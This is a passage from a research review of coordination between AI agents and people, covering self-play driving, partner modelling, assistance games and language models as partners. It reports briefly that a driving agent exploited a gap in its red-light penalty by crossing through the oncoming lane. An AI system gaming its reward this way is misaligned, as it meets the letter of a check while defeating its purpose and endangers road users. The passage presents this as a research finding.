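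The designers added other kinds of variety by hand. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They also kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, because an agent that weights early rewards more heavily than late ones would otherwise learn to run long lights.

Gigaflow's lane term shows how human knowledge enters the simulator. The agent doesn't have to find out which side of the road people drive on, because someone who knew the convention wrote it into the map, which gives each lane's direction, and into the reward, which is higher when the agent follows that direction.

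This kind of knowledge is easy to obtain, though, because governments have already written down which side to drive on and what a red light means. Nobody has published an equivalent code for Diplomacy alliances. Traffic law is less specific about how big a gap to accept or when to let someone merge, and Gigaflow's reward has no term for these, so its agents develop their own conventions through self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues also object that reward design is laborious and brittle, because it is hard to predict what behaviour a given reward will produce.

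### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, ran into this problem in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained two agents by Gigaflow's general method on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to use the result in a real car. The first three rows of the table give scores out of 100 (higher is better) on routes in CARLA, a driving simulator.

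| Test | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, Transformer network | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

This was not a strict replication. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on the equivalent of 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu agents had not trained on. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many skills appeared only after 90 million km or more, so extra training might have closed much of the gap.

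Some failures came from the reward, which penalised agents for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the Transformer agent learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected. Nearly all the rest came from a difference in rules, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

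The agents also often ignored stop signs, but their reward had no penalty for this. The researchers left it out because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In 62% of 117 violations, there was nobody to give way to. In 14%, the agent failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The most informative test, which did not involve CARLA, used 63 junctions and roundabouts. In each, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, the opposite of the human rule. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases.

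These agents had learned to negotiate a junction with copies of themselves without learning who has priority. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. More training might make the negotiation smoother, but there is little reason to expect more training to teach the rule people follow, because the reward doesn't favour the main road.

The agents also relied too much on other drivers' cooperation. They sometimes pulled out to overtake when a car was coming towards them, and both cars then braked and stayed there. The researchers say they haven't found a general way to calculate whether a driver has yielded properly, which makes proper yielding hard to reward. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

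### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already applied anchored self-play, the method behind Diplodocus, to driving in 2024. Their version, *human-regularised PPO*, uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method made agents more human-like and better at driving among recorded traffic. But their simulator was so slow that 140 million steps of practice on 200 scenes took five days, too long to try many different amounts of data.

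With a faster simulator, Cornelisse and colleagues could measure how much data the anchor needs. They call their method *spiced self-play*, and it has three steps:

1. They take a sample of nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each one, an expert was driving Waymo's car by hand. They work out the action that would have moved the car from each recorded position to the next, and clone a policy τ from these actions.
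2. They freeze the clone, which becomes the anchor.
3. They train a new policy π from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. An agent gets +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. At every step, the training also penalises it by λ × D(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075.

The whole process takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

D is the KL divergence that the Diplomacy agents use, but with the two policies in the opposite order. The driving penalty, D(τ ‖ π), is large when the agent rarely does things that people often do, whereas Diplodocus's penalty, D(π ‖ τ), is large when the agent often does things that people rarely do.

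With the driving penalty, the best policy for a single choice is

π(a) = λ × τ(a) / (μ − Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the value of action a and μ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, where people choose A 90% of the time but B is worth one point more, Diplodocus's penalty left A with a probability of 0.04%. The driving penalty leaves it with about 9%, so the common human action never quite disappears.

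The two penalties also differ for actions that the clone never takes. Diplodocus's formula multiplies by τ(a), so if τ(a) is zero, π(a) is zero too, however valuable the action is. Under the driving penalty, an agent can still learn such an action if it is valuable enough. The clone was trained on only 30 minutes of driving, which may not include an emergency stop. This difference could be one reason why such a small sample works, but Cornelisse and colleagues didn't compare the two directions.

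### What the demonstrations changed

The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, an agent drove one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent drove into something in front of it. The last column shows SMART, a model that learns by imitation alone. The version of SMART trained on the full dataset also received extra fine-tuning.

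| Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | At-fault collisions, imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | Not applicable |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days (full dataset) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 1.6% |

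Thirty minutes of demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference, since the last three anchored results are within each other's margins of error. The agents also drove far better than the clones that anchored them. Driving one car among the replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone reached its goal without an incident 37% of the time, compared with 97% for the agent trained with it. Here, at least, the anchor left plenty of room for improvement, although *TerraZero* (2026) argues that human-regularised PPO ties an agent to recorded behaviour instead of letting self-play explore.

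However, anchored agents left the road about twice as often as agents trained without demonstrations, regardless of how much data they had. With 10 minutes of data, they also had more collisions overall. The combined rate of collisions and leaving the road was 3.3% with no demonstrations and 3.4% with 30 minutes.

Much of the improvement therefore depends on counting only collisions that were the agent's fault. Collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% of scenes without demonstrations to 2.5% with 10 minutes of demonstrations and 1.3% with 30 minutes. This is likely because the anchored agents drove more slowly. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the others, and a replayed car can't brake for a slower one in front of it. Real drivers would avoid many of these collisions, so focusing on the at-fault figure is reasonable, but calling the anchored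 agents "three times safer" would overstate the result.

Crash severity is better evidence for the anchor. Without demonstrations, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely. With the anchor, 2% did, or about one crash in the whole test. The anchored agents also kept longer following distances and yielded more at junctions.

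### How far the result goes

The agent trained without demonstrations is a weak example of self-play. Its reward doesn't account for speed or comfort, and it rushes because earlier rewards count for more. Gigaflow's reward directly addresses some of these problems. Cornelisse and colleagues show that 30 minutes of human driving data improves on a bare reward, but they didn't test a Gigaflow agent in the same scenes, so we can't tell from their results whether the data would also improve on a carefully designed reward.

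Their agents also used human data beyond the 30 minutes. Every practice scene took its map and starting positions from a recording, and each road user's goal was its last recorded position. The researchers used up to 50,000 of these scenes, or 125 hours of traffic, and the agent "without human data" practised in them too.

The number of these scenes mattered more than the demonstrations. On the 200 test scenes with the most interaction between drivers, an agent without demonstrations caused a collision 46.2% of the time after practising in 10 scenes and 4.9% after practising in 50,000. Adding the 30-minute anchor lowered this to 2.6%. The practice scenes don't have to come from recordings, since Gigaflow used random starts on synthetic maps. *SHRED* (2026) also generates its starting situations, and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without recorded paths.

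The comparison with imitation is closer in these harder scenes as well. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents keep the same lead, but their figures don't support this. Imitation from the full dataset caused a collision in 2.7% of runs, within the anchored agents' range of 2.1% to 3.0%. Anchored self-play still needed thousands of times less demonstration data to reach similar collision rates.

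Replayed drivers also don't react, which is a more basic problem. If the agent edges forward at a junction, a person might wave it through, brake or sound the horn, but a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does. The researchers also trained agents among replayed cars. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay scenes, better than any in the table, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with their own copies. An agent can evidently do well on the replay test by learning to treat other drivers as moving obstacles. BCP had a similar advantage with cloned cooks, but lost much of it with people.

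Cornelisse and colleagues ran a second test in which the other cars reacted, using the same driving formula as Gigaflow's benchmarks. In the 200 hard scenes, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, a smaller gain than with replayed traffic. The three-hour anchor lowered them only to 3.6%, a change within the margin of error. These cars follow simple rules, so an agent gains less from knowing how people drive. No live person took part in any of the tests, and the researchers say how well the results would carry over to real roads is an open question.

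### A larger anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses an anchor made from far more data, a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The model sees the whole scene and gives a probability for each road user's next movement, while the agent it trains sees only its own surroundings. The agent is rewarded for movements that the model considers likely, and it also receives a penalty of the form D(π ‖ τ), the same direction as in Diplomacy. That direction makes more sense here because a low probability from a model trained on 500,000 scenes is fairly good evidence that people don't make that movement.

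Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, their anchored agent 0.741 and the imitation model 0.766. The anchored agent was far smaller than the imitation model and ran about ten times as fast, which helps when simulating traffic. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, anchoring to 30 minutes of human data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and larger samples didn't raise it further. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues trained for a twentieth as many steps and replayed pedestrians and cyclists from recordings during training.

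The lack of improvement after 30 minutes may also be due more to the clones than to human driving. All of them used the same simple network with no memory, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limited realism. A better network might have learned more from 30 hours.

| Method | Reward terms | Demonstrations | Maps and starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Nine | None | Synthetic maps, random starts |
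| Spiced self-play | Three: goal, collision, leaving the road | 10 minutes to 30 hours | Up to 50,000 recorded scenes |
| SPACeR | The same three, plus a reward for human-like movements | 500,000 scenes, used to train the anchor | 10,000 recorded scenes |

Chang and colleagues also found that, with the anchor in place, they could remove the reward for reaching a goal without hurting performance. Recordings can therefore partly replace a reward, as Gigaflow's reward partly replaces recordings. Which to use depends partly on the convention. A penalty for running a red light is easy to write, although the Tartu agents found a way round theirs. A rule for giving way is much harder to write, but people give way constantly in the recordings.

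## Does the agent need an explicit model of its partner?

The driving agents trained by self-play, with or without human recordings, choose their speed and steering directly from what they observe. A planner would first estimate how likely a car on a side road is to pull out, then decide how to respond. Whether that extra step is worthwhile is a separate question from whether the agent needs human data.

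The best argument for an explicit model is that people can inspect and reuse it. If a car brakes for no obvious reason, its developers can look up what it predicted the other driver would do. If a passenger wants a gentler ride, a planner can keep its predictions about other drivers and plan with a new reward, while a directly learned policy would usually need more training. A model can also be learned from few examples if its designer builds in the right assumptions, for example, that drivers try not to crash.

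On the other hand, an agent that doesn't predict its partner's moves when it acts can't be misled by a wrong prediction. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiments, a planner with a slightly inaccurate partner model got stuck in loops, while a policy trained with the same kind of model did well. A policy that remembers earlier steps can also adapt to its partner without an explicit model, as FCP agents do. But a bad partner model can still do harm in training, because the policy learns habits that suit that model.

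### How inference about a partner works

Most methods start by assuming that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. The *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model expresses this as

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is how much action a is worth to the person and β is how reliably they pick the best one. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. This is the formula for the Diplomacy agents' anchored search with β = 1/λ and an anchor that treats every action as equally common.

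People also want different things, so the agent considers several *types* of partner. Suppose one type of cook values fetching a plate one point more than fetching an onion, and another type has the opposite preference. With β = 1.39, the first type fetches a plate with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

The agent can then use *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have done what the partner just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the types are equally likely at first and the partner fetches a plate, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of the first type rises to 0.80. After a second plate, the products are 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability of the first type rises to 0.94. The chance that the partner will fetch a plate next time is 0.94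 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, so the agent should probably go for an onion.

How quickly the agent becomes confident depends on β:

| β | Chance that a cook fetches the preferred item | Probability of the first type after one plate | After two plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the list of types, what each type values, and β. If the list is wrong, more observations may not help, because Bayes' rule can only move probability between the types on the list. For example, a person who fetches plates and onions equally often is neither type. Yet after watching 100 of this person's choices with β = 1.39, the agent has about a three in four chance of being more than 99% sure that the person is a specific one of the two types.

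The agent can also be slow to notice a change. After ten plates in a row, the odds favour the first type by more than a million to one. If the person then switches to onions, the agent must see ten onions before the odds are even again.

### Planning without human data

Bayesian Delegation, the cooking agent that Wang and colleagues built without human data, gets its types from the recipe. Each type is a possible division of labour d, such as one cook chopping the tomato while the other chops the lettuce. The agent calculates

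P(d | actions so far) ∝ P(d) × Π exp(β × Q(a)),

where the product runs over every cook's action at every step, and Q(a) is the value of that action for finishing the job that d gives the cook. The agent gets Q by planning how it would do the job itself. The starting probabilities P(d) come from the state of the kitchen. Jobs that can't begin yet get zero, and quicker jobs get more weight. The agent resets these probabilities whenever a job ends or a new one becomes possible, so old evidence doesn't build up for long.

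Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows how many steps teams of identical agents took to finish a meal, averaged over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe.

| Agent | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Without updating its beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| With equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never gives two cooks the same job | 71.6 | 67.2 |
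| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, learning from the partner's actions saved only about two steps, roughly one standard error, while good starting probabilities saved 15. Learning saved more with three cooks, about seven steps, but made only a small difference when the researchers paired different kinds of agent (48.3 steps compared with 50.0). Much of the agent's success therefore came from knowing the recipe and which jobs were quickest, which requires no inference about the partner.

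They also asked 45 people to watch short scenes of two agents cooking and judge what each was trying to do. Bayesian Delegation's estimates matched these judgements better than those of the other versions. This suggests that the method interprets actions somewhat as people do. The participants never cooked with the agent, though, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be a good partner.

### When the assumptions are right, and when they are wrong

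Swamy and colleagues tested how much data each approach needs on a simulated three-lane road. Trucks block the centre and right lanes ahead, so a robot car in the centre lane has to move left while another driver comes up from behind. The robot does best by merging in front, because the driver will slow down to avoid a crash. The driver is also simulated, so the researchers could control exactly how wrong each model was.

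The theory-of-mind learner assumed that the driver was maximising a weighted sum of five features, including progress along the road and distance from other cars, so it only had to learn the weights. The black-box learner used a neural network to predict the driver's moves without assuming any goal. Both learners used their predictions to plan, and both had already been given recordings of the driver alone on the road. A model-free learner used PPO to train a policy directly.

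| Method | Result with the original driver |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Merged in front before seeing any interaction, and improved with data |
| Black box, trained on a robot driving at constant speed | Let the driver pass, and didn't improve |
| Black box, trained on its own driving | Let the driver pass, and didn't improve |
| Black box, also shown the best possible driving | Eventually did about as well as theory of mind, with roughly ten times as much data |
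| Model-free | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up |

The third row shows how a model can prevent an agent from learning. The network initially predicted that the driver wouldn't react to the robot, so the robot never tried to merge in front. Its new data therefore contained no examples of the driver making room, and the prediction stayed wrong. More data would not have fixed this unless the robot had tried merging in front despite the prediction.

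These are the best possible conditions for theory of mind, because the simulated driver chose its actions exactly as the learner's model assumed. The model-free learner also had to learn how cars move, which the planners were given, so the lack of a partner model does not fully explain its poor result.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind learner still did better with little data. The black-box learner caught up in most cases but never overtook it, although the researchers expect it usually would with enough of the right data.

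But theory of mind sometimes succeeded because of a wrong prediction. It predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. The merge turned out well over a longer period, but the planner looked only a few steps ahead and would have rejected it if the prediction had been accurate, so the two errors cancelled out. On a real road, expecting an aggressive driver to give way could cause a crash, so this success is weak evidence that the approach is robust. The researchers didn't test model-free learning with changed drivers, so the results don't show whether a directly learned policy copes better when the assumptions are wrong.

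### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

In an assistance game, only the person knows the goal, so predicting their actions also means working out what they want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a game in Minecraft, where players build things from blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The team gains a point for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and loses a point for each mistake.

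There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many to list as types, so AssistanceZero's network estimates how likely each kind of block is at each position in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action. A search uses both predictions to try out sequences of moves, and the network learns to choose the moves that the search selects. AlphaZero learns in much the same way but starts with the rules and goal of its game, while AssistanceZero has to predict the goal.

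Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with PPO. They trained both with a simulated person cloned from recordings, then tested both with the same clone in 1,000 games using houses that neither had seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 72% | 203 | 0% |
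| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero, with the search switched off after training | 80% | 158 | 27% |

PPO had to learn to guess the house while also learning to act on the guess, and its reward depended partly on what the simulated person did. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version of PPO had no memory, was rewarded only for its own blocks, and got an extra training signal for placing the right ones. Memory alone is therefore not always enough for an agent to learn to adapt. Memory was still necessary for AssistanceZero, which built nothing useful without it.

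Switching off the search in the finished assistant made no difference. Planning with explicit predictions helped the network learn, but after training the network could choose actions directly, as a model-free agent does. This suggests that an explicit model can help in training even if the finished agent doesn't plan with it.

Sixteen people then built a house with different assistants, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human player and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate a human assistant. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < .05). Participants liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This test with people didn't include a PPO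 assistant, so the evidence that planning beats model-free learning in this game comes from tests with simulated people.

### Which human model to practise with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and chose a different simulated person as the practice partner for the assistant that people tested. They had recorded only 18 games by five people, and half of the games included a human assistant. The table shows four of the eight models. Its second column gives the typical probability each model assigned to the action a person took when building alone, calculated from the published prediction errors. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, so a probability of 15% is good.

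| Human model | Probability given to the person's action | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational, trained with PPO | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Near-optimal, trained with AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Clone of the recordings | 15% | 41% |
| Clone with anchored search | 14% | 75% |
| *Real people* | – | 80% |

The two models trained only on the game's reward predicted people badly and built much faster than people do. The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the other models. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst. A lower β would have slowed the Boltzmann model, but probably by making it place blocks at random, which isn't why people are slow.

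The clone had the opposite problem. It predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding the anchored search from the Diplomacy agents used the reward to improve the clone's skill while keeping the habits it had learned from the recordings. This brought its speed close to that of real people with little loss of accuracy, and assistants built with models of this kind performed best overall.

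Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, also combined self-play with human recordings in the kitchen game. A clone normally starts with random network weights, so it has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people cook. Yang and colleagues instead started it with the weights of a self-play agent trained across many kitchens. They reasoned that people act more like experts than like random players, so the clone only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from experts.

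The clones learned to imitate a simulated person from 20 games, each in a different kitchen. The simulation's settings were partly fitted to human data. In five test kitchens, the clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup when paired with a copy of itself, while the clone that started from self-play scored much closer to the simulated person.

The two clones had almost the same prediction error, though only one could cook. The simulated person spent more than half the game waiting, so a clone could predict most actions fairly well by waiting too. A model of a person can therefore predict well on average and still be useless as a practice partner.

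Agents that practised with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. Agents that practised with the ordinary clone, a poor model of a human, did worse than plain self-play in many kitchens. These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the simulated person differed from a self-play cook mainly in being slower. Modelling a person with unusual conventions might take many more recordings.

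### Inferring the partner's intention without planning

An agent can also estimate what its partner is doing and use the estimate to choose among policies it has already learned. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues propose this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) because, like Sheng and Paleja, they think an agent trained with a pool of partners tends to settle for one safe way of playing.

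They illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or passes for no points. He then sees the number. The game lasts 16 rounds, and there are 4! = 24 possible codes for matching signals to numbers. Memory is enough in principle, because Bob knows the code once he has seen every signal, but a single agent trained as Bob with many different Alices did well when the pool of Alices was small and fell behind as the pool grew.

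Their method for the kitchen game sorts the practice partners into groups that cook well together and trains a separate specialist for each group. For each group, a network learns to predict which of 44 intentions a partner has next, such as taking an onion from the pile. A general network learns to make the same predictions from all the groups. With a new partner, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's and switches to that group's specialist.

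This approach did at least as well as a single agent trained with all the partners in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. In Counter Circuit, its lead widened as the pool grew from 5 partners to 75. But scores stayed similar when six basic actions, such as moving left, replaced the 44 intentions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sorting the partners and training specialists rather than understanding what a partner intends. All the test partners were simulated.

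Inference should matter more when the partner is out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP, a method that gives an agent with a limited view a second memory used only to track its partner. One part estimates where the partner is, given that a cook last seen four steps ago can be at most four squares away. Another predicts what the partner will do in the next few steps and over the rest of the game. These estimates are extra inputs to a policy trained with PPO, and the agent doesn't plan with them.

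With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, PIP outscored the next best method by 249 to 166 in the most open kitchen, 126 to 77 in a ring-shaped one, and 78 to 62 in a third. In the last kitchen, the scores were 25 and 24, a difference well within the margin of error. PIP also generates its practice partners in a new way, so we can't tell from these scores how much its estimates of the partner contributed.

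### Does a partner model reduce the need for human data?

A partner model can reduce the amount of human data an agent needs, but only if the model's assumptions are roughly right. Swamy and colleagues' theory-of-mind learner needed little data because it only had to learn five weights rather than a driver's whole behaviour. 18 recorded games were enough for Laidlaw and colleagues' agent because most of its skill came from search. In both cases, the designers also knew what a person in that situation would be trying to do.

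An agent may keep much of the benefit of a partner model by using it to train a policy and then acting directly from that policy, as the finished AssistanceZero agent can. Unlike a planner, it would not need accurate predictions at every step. But none of these studies compared the two approaches in tests with real people.

An agent doesn't need recordings if its designer can list the possible types of partner, but that list may be incomplete, just as HSP's list of preferences may be. In the household where everyone washes a pan before using it, a noisily rational model with no pan-washing type will treat each wash as a random mistake, and the agent will keep expecting people to put the next pan straight on the stove.

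## Language models as partners and as simulated people

A language model has probably learned that people wash pans from the recipes, novels and complaints about flatmates in its pretraining text, even if no designer lists that behavior. An agent built on such a model therefore draws on human data even if nobody has recorded people doing the agent's task.

Most of this is general human data about how people talk, reason and live. Task data records people doing the same job as the agent, such as the games that Carroll and colleagues collected in each kitchen. General data might be enough to predict that a cook will wash a pan, but probably not which way a particular person will walk around the Coordination Ring.

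A language model's roles as partner and as simulated person overlap when people have written about the task. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a small version of Hanabi with each other. In a common kind of failure, the model receiving a hint relied on the "Good Touch Principle", a convention among human players that every card a hint points out will eventually be played, but the model giving the hint hadn't followed it. The receiving model had learned the convention in pretraining but had no reliable way to tell whether its partner was using it.

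### Partners in coordination games

Language models still score lower in full Hanabi than agents trained for it by self-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with more than 23 for the best self-play agents and roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models got these scores with prompts that explained Hanabi strategy and listed what each card could still be. When they had to track the possible cards themselves, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7.

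But self-play agents get their high scores partly from private codes that unfamiliar partners don't understand. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4-turbo, an older model, with off-belief agents it had never played with. GPT-4-turbo averaged 15.0 points with a level 1 agent and 13.7 with its own copy. A self-play agent averaged 23.7 with its own copy but 11.3 with the level 1 agent. Each average comes from only three games, so the difference between 13.7 and 15.0 means little, but the self-play agent's drop is large. Ramesh and colleagues found that teams mixing o4-mini with one copy of Grok-3-mini scored between teams made up of either model alone, although they tested only one pair of models.

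A low score in Hanabi can also depend on the scoring rule. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in Ramesh and colleagues' two-player games but 5.4 with the human proxies in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. The partners were different, and Ramesh and colleagues also let a team keep its points after losing all its lives.

In the kitchen game, Agashe and colleagues paired GPT-4-turbo with cloned human proxies. The table averages the scores from the two starting positions.

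| Kitchen | BCP | HSP | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 160 | Not reported | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 126 | 259 | 190 |
| Coordination Ring | 128 | 160 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 68 | Not reported | 100 |
| Counter Circuit | 64 | 107 | 120 |

GPT-4-turbo roughly matched or beat BCP in every kitchen without any recordings of people cooking. It played only one game from each position, so its scores are rough. It also chose actions such as "pick up an onion" and left a hand-written program to work out the steps, so it had much less to learn than the other agents. Still, the result fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause most failures in these kitchens. A language model's training isn't limited to a narrow range of situations, so it is less likely to fail when a plate is in an odd place.

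Agashe and colleagues found the language models too slow for real-time play. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) addresses this by having a language model write decision trees that predict the partner's behaviour and choose the agent's actions.

Hayler and colleagues used smaller games to find out why newer models fail to coordinate. One was a version of the cat-and-dog game from research on off-belief learning. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a barrier and show Bob the animal, or she can send a free but ambiguous signal with a light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat". In one game, GPT-5.2 played Bob and described "light on = dog" as the natural convention in its written reasoning, so the pair failed. Average scores across different pairs of models were well below the 5 points that Alice can guarantee by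 removing the barrier.

More capable models weren't reliably better. The fairly small Qwen3-14B usually removed the barrier, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Familiar words can help, however. In a game where players must work out what a hint refers to, the models matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies. One strategy is to assume that an unfamiliar label belongs to the object that has no label yet. An agent trained from scratch would struggle to find these strategies because the words mean nothing to it.

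But words can also introduce a competing convention. When one lever had a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow pointing at it, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward. Schelling's respondents also had several places in New York to choose from, but most shared enough background to pick the same station.

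Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. But it made them too cautious in games where players can build a convention as they go, because they kept choosing the safe option. None of these three studies paired the models with real people.

### Training with a simulated user

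A language model can also simulate the person in a conversation. One model acts as a user with a goal, and another learns to be a better assistant by talking to it. This resembles BCP, except that the practice partner is often a general-purpose model following a prompt instead of a clone trained on recordings.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this method to correct a weakness in ordinary training, which usually rewards an assistant for its next reply alone. An assistant trained that way tends to answer a vague request at once, even when a question would save time later. CollabLLM instead estimates how a reply m will affect the rest of the conversation:

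value of m = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation),

where the average runs over several possible continuations with the simulated user, and

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + rating by a judge.

Task success might mean that the final code works. The length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the conversation, and λ sets the penalty for each token. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as how well the assistant engages the user.

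Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text into words but doesn't mention punctuation. If the assistant asks about it, the final program always works (1), the conversation is short (−0.1) and the judge gives 0.8, for a total of 1.7. If the assistant guesses, the program works half the time (0.5), corrections make the conversation longer (−0.2) and the judge gives 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Under a reward for immediate success, the question would earn nothing because it contains no code.

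Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They took the users' goals from existing articles, coding problems and maths problems. The table shows results with simulated users for the version that kept learning from new simulated conversations. That version learned by comparing better and worse replies.

| Measure | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
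|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity out of 100, averaged over the three tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

Interactivity improved most, but the training reward included a judge's rating of it. The same model also simulated the user in both training and testing, so these results could overstate the benefit for people, as BCP's scores with a cloned proxy did.

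The study with real users is better evidence. In it, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

This shows that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that people prefer, but not how realistic the simulated user has to be, because the study with people didn't compare simulators. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so some of the gain may come from extra training in general.

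### How simulated users differ from real ones

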